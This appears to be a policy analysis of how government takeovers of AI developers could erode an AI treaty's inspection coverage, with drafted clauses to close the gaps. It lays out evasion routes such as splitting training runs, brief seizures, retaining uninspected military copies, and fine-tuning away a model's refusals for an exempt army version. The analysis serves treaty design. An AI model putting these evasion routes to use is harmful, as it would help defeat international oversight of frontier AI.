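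Complying with such a treaty could lead a government to take over private AI chips. The draft requires each party to bring its larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities. It lets companies keep owning the chips, but the commentary suggests that the United States could use its power to take private property with compensation. If a treaty's coverage depended on who owned the chips, and state developers were exempt, a government that seized chips to comply would also remove them from the treaty's coverage.

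No government has adopted the MIRI draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### A takeover on day 40 of a training run

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on a treaty's wording. A private developer starts a 90-day training run that will take 5 × 10²⁶ operations, at a steady rate of about 5.6 × 10²⁴ a day. The treaty requires an inspection within 27 days after any run passes 10²⁶ operations.

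- **Day 18:** the run passes 10²⁶ operations.
- **Day 40:** a government order arrives. The developer has done about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and 2.8 × 10²⁶ remain.
- **Day 45:** the inspection is due.
- **Day 90:** the run ends.

The order could be a rated order, where the defence ministry wants the finished model before other customers get it and the company's managers stay in charge. Or the government could requisition the company and have officials run its offices and data centre from day 40.

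The treaty's scope clause could exempt developers that a party owns or controls (owner-based), exempt models intended exclusively for military use (use-based), or allow no exemptions (development-based).

| Rule | Rated order on day 40 | Requisition on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-based | The inspection goes ahead, unless the government persuades the other parties that one order amounts to control | The company becomes exempt, and the inspection lapses |
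| Use-based | The inspection goes ahead, because the company will also sell the model to the public | The inspection lapses if the government intends the model only for the army; otherwise it goes ahead |
| Development-based | The inspection goes ahead | The inspection is still due, and refusing it is a breach |

The rated order makes little difference under any of the rules. Requisition under the owner-based rule reduces the treaty's coverage the most. The takeover comes five days before the first inspection, so inspectors check neither the 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations already completed nor the 2.8 × 10²⁶ that remain. If the government had waited until day 46, inspectors would have seen half of the run.

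The other parties could argue that the duty arose on day 18, when the run crossed the threshold, and that the government had until day 45 to perform it. The government would reply that the treaty provides for inspecting covered developers, and that there was none to inspect on day 45. Both readings are reasonable, and a court would need months to choose between them, by which time the run would be over.

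Under the use-based rule, the status of a model still in training depends on what officials say they intend to do with it, because it has no users yet. Inspectors cannot observe that intent. A government that took over the company to protect the model from theft might honestly mean to return the model to commercial use, in which case the inspection would go ahead. Another government could declare the model purely military on day 40 and change its mind on day 91.

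An owner-based treaty could instead cover only developers that a party owns or controls. The run would then have no treaty duties for its first 40 days, until officials arrived. If the treaty counted the operations already done, the run would be over the threshold immediately and the inspection would be due on day 67. If it counted only operations under state control, the run would cross the threshold on day 58 and the inspection would be due on day 85, five days before the run ended.

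Development-based rules have their own weak point in the definition of a run. Officials could stop the training on day 40, save the partly trained model, and finish it in three new runs of about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations each. The finished model would be the same as if the training had not been split. But each new run would be below 10²⁶, so the rules would not apply to it unless the treaty counted all the operations that had gone into the model.

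The existing texts would treat this run very differently. The Council of Europe's convention would probably not cover the training on any of the 90 days, because nobody could use the model yet. The run would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on the second day, and a company that planned to sell the model in Europe would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, so the Commission would know about the model before the government's order arrived. The MIRI draft would forbid the run from the start, and the run would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over four hours. A government that seized the developer on day 40 would therefore take over a run that it should have prevented more than five weeks earlier.

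The earlier a duty falls due, the less a later change in the developer's status can undo. The hypothetical treaty was vulnerable to such a change because it allowed 27 days between the crossing and the inspection.

### One model serving the army and the public

The five-part table above assumes that a developer's activities are easy to separate, which is often untrue when one model serves everyone.

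A treaty that classified whole companies would not distinguish between a developer's public and military services. It would cover both if the company were private and neither if officials ran it. The AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, so it still covers a product that the public and the army share, apart from the army's own use of it. The convention separates the two services by purpose, but both use the same model, which the developer trained only once. To check that training to protect the public, an overseer would have to examine a model that the army also relies on. The government could object that the findings would reveal the model's weaknesses to an enemy.

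The developer could avoid the conflict by giving the army its own version. Suppose it trains the finished model from the example for another 10²⁴ operations, only 0.2% of the original training, to remove its refusals and teach it military vocabulary. The army's version is now exclusively military and falls outside the use-based rule, while inspectors still see a public version that refuses dangerous requests. A development-based treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover the extra training either, if it counted each run separately.

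The MIRI draft would cover this run. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of a finished model, and the run would use ten times that many. Scher and colleagues wrote the limit mainly for models trained before the agreement, many of which people can already download, but it would work just as well against an army that wanted to adapt a commercial model.

### A partly requisitioned data centre

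A government might take only part of a company, as the army did at Montgomery Ward. If it requisitions 40 percent of the data centre's chips on day 40, the company continues its run on the rest. The remaining 50 days of work then take about 83 days, so the run ends around day 123.

Under the owner-based rule, the company's share of the building stays covered and the army's share becomes exempt. But the army might have taken a copy of the partly trained model. If it continues the training on its own chips, those chips will need another 45 days to do 10²⁶ operations, even though the model has already been trained with 2.2 × 10²⁶. Inspectors could visit the company's half while the army trained a near-identical model behind a partition. Measurements of the building's electricity use would not show whose chips were doing what.

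The MIRI draft again bases its coverage on hardware. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place or work together over a network, and it covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The army's chips and the company's would therefore remain in a single declared facility, whoever legally possessed them. The army would still have to declare its work, though it could ask for the less intrusive inspection that sensitive sites may receive.

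A government that requisitioned a data centre in a war might prefer to move the chips to a base. The draft normally requires 14 days' notice of a transfer and prior approval from the technical body. An emergency transfer "for safety or security reasons" requires only notice as soon as practicable and verification afterwards. Article II does not define a security reason, and a government at war would think it had one. The other parties could therefore lose track of the chips for the first days of a crisis.

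### A company returned to its owners

Requisition is normally temporary. Suppose officials ran the hypothetical company under the owner-based exemption, finished the model on day 90, and returned the company to its shareholders on day 200. The treaty would apply to the company again, but it requires inspection of training runs, and none would be under way. The company could sell a model that no foreign inspector had examined, even though it was trained with five times the threshold amount of computing.

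This gives a government an incentive to take companies over briefly, like the quick conversions of merchant ships that Austria-Hungary wanted to prohibit in 1907. The government would need to control an AI developer for only 50 days to complete the run in the example, and the owners might welcome the arrangement.

The existing texts handle the model's return to civilian use better than the invented treaty does, though none deals with it expressly. The AI Act would cover the model once it reached civilian users, whoever had trained it. Under the convention's explanatory report, a system developed under the research exemption should in principle comply with the convention when it becomes available, including in its design and development. A regulator could therefore examine work that was exempt when the developer did it. The report has no such sentence for work done under the security or defence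 exemption.

Inspectors who arrived late would also learn less. They could test the finished model for dangerous abilities, which is valuable whatever the model's history. But they might not learn whether officials had trained it to behave differently for certain users, or what data the army had used, since those records could be classified. Secrecy laws might prevent the engineers who knew from telling them, even after those engineers returned to a private company.

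When the army left, it would probably keep a copy of the model. The treaty would cover the company's copy from day 200, but under an owner-based rule the army's copy would remain exempt for as long as the army kept it. The army could go on improving its copy without inspection.

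## Treaty clauses that would keep coverage steady in a crisis

If a treaty covered every large training run, whoever carried it out, a government would gain little by changing a developer's status. But governments will probably insist on some exemption for military work, so drafters also need clauses that limit what an exemption can remove from coverage. The wording given for each clause is invented to show what the clause would have to do, and the numbers are only examples.

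### Coverage by activity and territory

> *"This Agreement applies to every training run above 10²⁶ operations within a Party's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, whoever owns or directs the developer. It applies in all circumstances, including armed conflict. Operations from earlier runs on the same model count towards the threshold."*

This is a development-based rule, and the words "under its control anywhere" extend it to a data centre on a military base abroad. Drafters would have to include such places expressly, because under Article 29 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) a treaty by default binds a party only in respect of its own territory. The last sentence of the clause closes the gap for split runs.

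The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closest to this approach. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make or use chemical weapons. They must also enforce the ban on people and companies within their jurisdiction, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a summary by the OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections. *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority, adds that plants making certain listed chemicals must report their work and accept international inspection. A government that seized a chemical plant would not escape these obligations, because the ban applies to the government as well as the company.

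The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker because most armies had decided they could do without those weapons before their governments banned them, while many armies now want better AI. The chemical ban also depends partly on intended use, since chlorine is legal for treating water but not for gassing soldiers. A limit on the size of training runs avoids arguments about intended use, but it also restricts harmless models. For states, the main drawback is that their armies' largest training runs would face the same limits and inspections as a company's.

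### Duties that survive a takeover

If a treaty exempts state developers, two clauses could protect inspections of work already under way. The first fixes a developer's duties at the start of a training run.

> *"For the whole of a training run, a developer keeps the duties it had on the day the run began. A later change of owner or control may add duties but may not remove them."*

In the earlier example of a takeover on day 40 of a 90-day run, the inspection due on day 45 would go ahead. The second sentence is for treaties that bind only state developers. Without it, a company that officials seized on day 40 would stay outside the treaty for the remaining 50 days.

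A government could avoid this clause by waiting to take over the company between runs, since the next run would begin under state control and be exempt. The clause therefore covers current runs more reliably than future ones, although a government facing an emergency may not be able to wait months for a run to finish.

The second clause covers finished models, records and computers that a government takes without taking the whole company.

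> *"An authority that takes control of a developer, or of computers the developer was using, takes over the related duties under this Agreement. It shall preserve the training records."*

Without this clause, a ministry could say that the duty to report had belonged to the company. If the company's records also disappeared, inspectors might never learn how much computing went into a model. The draft by Scher and colleagues reduces this risk by requiring a report before any training run above 10²² operations. The report must include the training code, the data and an estimate of total operations. The treaty's technical body can also ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model, so some evidence would exist from before a takeover.

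Together these clauses would make a government admit foreign inspectors within days of seizing a lab, perhaps while the lab's engineers were leaving. Drafters could let the government postpone an inspection by 14 days but not cancel it. In the example, inspectors would then arrive by day 59, with a month of the run left.

The government might still dispute whether it controlled the company. A useful model for such cases is paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s standard inspection agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It lets the IAEA's board call for urgent action needed for verification even while a dispute about the agreement continues. An AI treaty could likewise have inspectors visit before the dispute about control is settled.

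### Prompt notice of compulsion orders

> *"A Party that orders a frontier developer to train, change, supply or withhold a model, or that takes possession of its property, shall notify the other Parties in confidence within 48 hours. The notice shall give the developer, the date and the type of measure, but need not give the purpose."*

This clause deals with companies that comply quietly. It would have covered the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026, but not the Pentagon's routine rated orders for other goods. The Dutch government's early, confidential notice to other governments about Nexperia suggests that a duty to notify is practical.

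The clause would not have covered Hegseth's threat to Anthropic, because he issued no order. Drafters could extend it to written demands that cite a legal power, but officials could get around that by making their threats orally.

The United States' voluntary agreement with the IAEA already includes a notice rule. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, but in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites to inspectors, except those "with direct national security significance". He did so partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. The *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an article-by-article analysis of a later protocol, shows that the United States kept the security exclusion when it gave inspectors wider access. Britain's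 agreement also allows exclusions for national security (UK government, 2018).

Under its agreement with the IAEA, the US government lists the sites that inspectors may choose from, and it can remove any of them. If the IAEA is already inspecting a site, the government must normally give advance notice of the removal date and of the amount and composition of the nuclear material there. It can skip the advance notice "in exceptional circumstances". A government takeover of an AI developer would nearly always happen in exceptional circumstances, so an AI treaty should allow late notice but still require the government to give it.

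The American agreement is a poor model for an AI treaty's coverage. Its inspections were never meant to stop the United States from having nuclear weapons, which the NPT allows. An AI treaty would exist largely to limit American and Chinese developers, so it might achieve little if either government could remove any site from inspection.

### Confidential inspection of military work

> *"Military use does not exempt a site or model from inspection. A Party may conceal information that does not bear on the duty under inspection. If this prevents inspectors from checking the duty, the Party shall offer them another way to do so."*

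The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a surprise "challenge inspection" of another member's territory, including its military bases. The host can cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. No member appears to have ever requested one, so there is little evidence of how well the rules would work against an uncooperative army.

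Scher and colleagues propose a similar inspection for AI. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and could face up to 20 visits a year. The inspectors would report only what was relevant to the treaty. However, each visit would need the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first would be only the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own army's lab. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of that convention's council vote to stop it, so the host cannot block it alone.

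Inspectors can also examine secret material without taking it away. INFCIRC/153 lets a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, provided the IAEA can examine them there. AI inspectors could likewise read training records on a computer kept on an army base.

If a chemical plant blanks its computer screens to protect secrets, inspectors can take a sample from a pipe instead. At an AI lab, the secrets and the evidence are often on the same computers. Inspectors could still estimate the size of a training run without reading the data, by counting the chips and measuring their activity. They would learn little about what the model could do, so an army could accept confidential checks on a training limit more easily than tests for dangerous abilities.

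### Renewed coverage on return to private hands

> *"Within 30 days of returning a developer to private control, a Party shall declare every model that the developer trained or changed under state control, and every copy that the Party keeps. This Agreement then applies to those models as if they had never been exempt."*

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 shows how a military exemption can be limited and temporary. A country without nuclear weapons may still use nuclear material for other military purposes, mainly submarine reactors. It can withdraw material from inspection as follows:

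1. It tells the IAEA about the activity and makes clear that the use breaks no promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes. It also makes clear that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons.
2. It agrees an arrangement with the IAEA that specifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances the exemption will last.
3. It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
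4. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but only to matters such as timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. Australia and Brazil have discussed such arrangements for planned submarines, but no country appears to have used one.

An AI treaty could copy the idea of an exemption with a firm limit. For example, an army could adapt a model in secret but would still have to obey the cap on training and report how many chips it was using.

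The nuclear comparison fails when the exemption ends, because an army can return a model to its developer and keep an identical copy, which is impossible with uranium. The clause therefore has to cover any copies the army keeps.

Older IAEA rules, also in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, offer a possible precedent for handling a model trained partly under an exemption. If a plant processes inspected and uninspected nuclear material together and cannot separate them, the whole batch is subject to inspection during processing. If operators blend the two, the entire blend stays under inspection when the inspected part supplies at least 30 percent of the fissionable isotopes and the blending enriches the uninspected part.

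In the day-40 example, 44 percent of the training took place before the takeover, so a similar 30 percent rule would bring the whole finished model back under the treaty. A simpler rule would suit AI better, and it should bring in the whole model if any of its training was covered. Nobody can separate what a model learned before day 40 in the way that operators can set aside part of a uranium blend.

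A government might keep control of a company longer to avoid declaring what it had done there. Drafters could set an end date for each exemption and allow renewal only if the government notifies the other parties again.

### Whether a state in crisis would leave or break the treaty

A government that feared losing a war might ignore all these clauses. It could withdraw from the treaty or refuse to let inspectors in, and no wording could prevent this. But treaty law makes it hard to withdraw both quickly and lawfully.

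Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* prevents a state from using its domestic law to excuse a breach. An order under the Defense Production Act would therefore not excuse cancelling an inspection that the AI treaty required. The article would not help if the AI treaty had an owner-based exemption, because a government takeover would then remove the duty to allow the inspection. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

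Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The original circumstances were an essential basis for their consent.
- The change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform.

A state can sometimes end a treaty because of an unforeseen, fundamental change in circumstances, but not if its own breach caused the change. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a 1977 treaty on Danube dams on this ground, even though communism had fallen since the treaty was signed. If an AI treaty had a clause about government takeovers of labs, a government would have little chance of arguing that its own takeover was unforeseen.

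*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that a state would have a stronger case under Article 62 if a country outside the treaty suddenly had a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But negotiators would probably discuss that danger too, which would make it harder to call unforeseen later. A state relying on Article 62 must also notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months. If any of them objects, the state must seek a peaceful settlement.

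Most arms-control treaties offer an easier way out through a withdrawal clause with a notice period. Finke recommends four months for AI, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. With that notice period, members could leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty started building one. He also warns that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. Scher and colleagues propose a year's notice. The table applies these periods, and those of some existing rules, to a government that gives notice on day 40 of the example.

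| Rule or proposal | Notice period | When the government's duties would end |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Day 130 |
| NPT | 3 months | About day 131 |
| Finke | 4 months | About day 162 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 | 6 months | About day 223 |
| Vienna Convention, where a treaty has no withdrawal clause but allows withdrawal | At least 12 months | Day 405 or later |
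| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | About day 405 |

The run ends on day 90, so even with the shortest notice period, a government that gave notice of withdrawal would still have to admit inspectors until after the run. It could not lawfully use withdrawal to avoid the inspection on day 45.

The plea of necessity excuses a breach without ending the treaty. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community. A state cannot rely on necessity if it helped to create the danger or if the treaty excludes the plea.

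A ministry that cancelled an inspection during a cyberattack on the power grid would need to show that no lesser step would have protected the grid. This would be difficult, because the treaty's rules would have let it postpone the inspection or have it done confidentially. Hungary's plea of necessity failed in the Danube case, and the court added that treaty duties apply again once the necessity ends.

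The Vienna Convention leaves open what happens to treaties in war. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on armed conflict start from the principle that war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. If a treaty has its own rules for wartime, those rules apply, which is a good reason to write "including armed conflict" into an AI treaty.

Under the International Law Commission's 2011 draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, a state acting in self-defence may suspend a treaty to the extent that it is incompatible with that defence. An aggressor may not suspend a treaty if doing so would benefit it. A state that intends to suspend a treaty because of a conflict must notify the other parties. The articles are not a treaty, and states have little experience applying them. They would not help a government in a standoff without fighting, because they cover only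 armed conflict.

### Open withdrawal and silent reclassification

Supporters of these clauses can accept that some states will leave or break the treaty, and still argue that a notified withdrawal or an open breach warns the other parties, whereas a quiet takeover under an owner-based exemption may not. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* also lets the other parties respond to a serious breach by suspending the treaty, though in a treaty with many parties this may require their unanimous agreement. They have no such right if a takeover lawfully removes a company from coverage. Under Article 44, withdrawal normally applies to the whole treaty, so a government that leaves loses its right to inspect its rivals, while one that only reclassifies a company keeps it.

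A warning may still be of limited use. In January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect almost immediately. The other parties disputed whether the withdrawal was valid, and Finke reports that the United Nations still does not recognize it as legitimate. Other governments knew of the danger for more than three years but failed to stop North Korea from testing a nuclear device in October 2006.

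States can also break a treaty without saying so. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Western governments had suspicions, but Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. An AI treaty with excellent coverage rules but no way to detect violations could fail in the same way.

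A clear prohibition would still help, because people inside a secret project could report it as a violation. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers who report violations and making secrecy agreements unenforceable against them. These protections would not cover an engineer reporting work that the treaty exempted, because that work would not be a violation.

States have a serious objection to giving notice: it could reveal military plans. Suppose a defence ministry orders a developer to adapt a model for tracking submarines two weeks before a naval operation. Even a notice that left out the purpose could alert an enemy. Drafters could have notices go only to an international agency with confidentiality rules like those of the IAEA, which generally may not share what it learns about one state with others. But the technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues must pass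 everything it receives to the United States and China, so it could not keep an American order secret from China. Delaying notice of military orders by 30 days would protect many operations. But in the earlier example, the other parties would then not hear of the takeover until about day 70, with only 20 days of the run left.

Major powers might also refuse to join a treaty without a defence exemption. The Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU AI Act both exempt defence work, and the American and British nuclear agreements exclude security activities. These comparisons are imperfect because, unlike many arms-control treaties, none of them was meant to limit the armed forces of the states that accepted it. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, with no exemption for military tests. But the treaty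 did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on stronger verification.

That history suggests that armies may accept a limit more readily than they accept inspectors. A treaty that applied its cap to military training runs but required lighter inspections of them would be easier to cheat on. A run above the cap would still be a breach, even if a government had seized the lab the day before.
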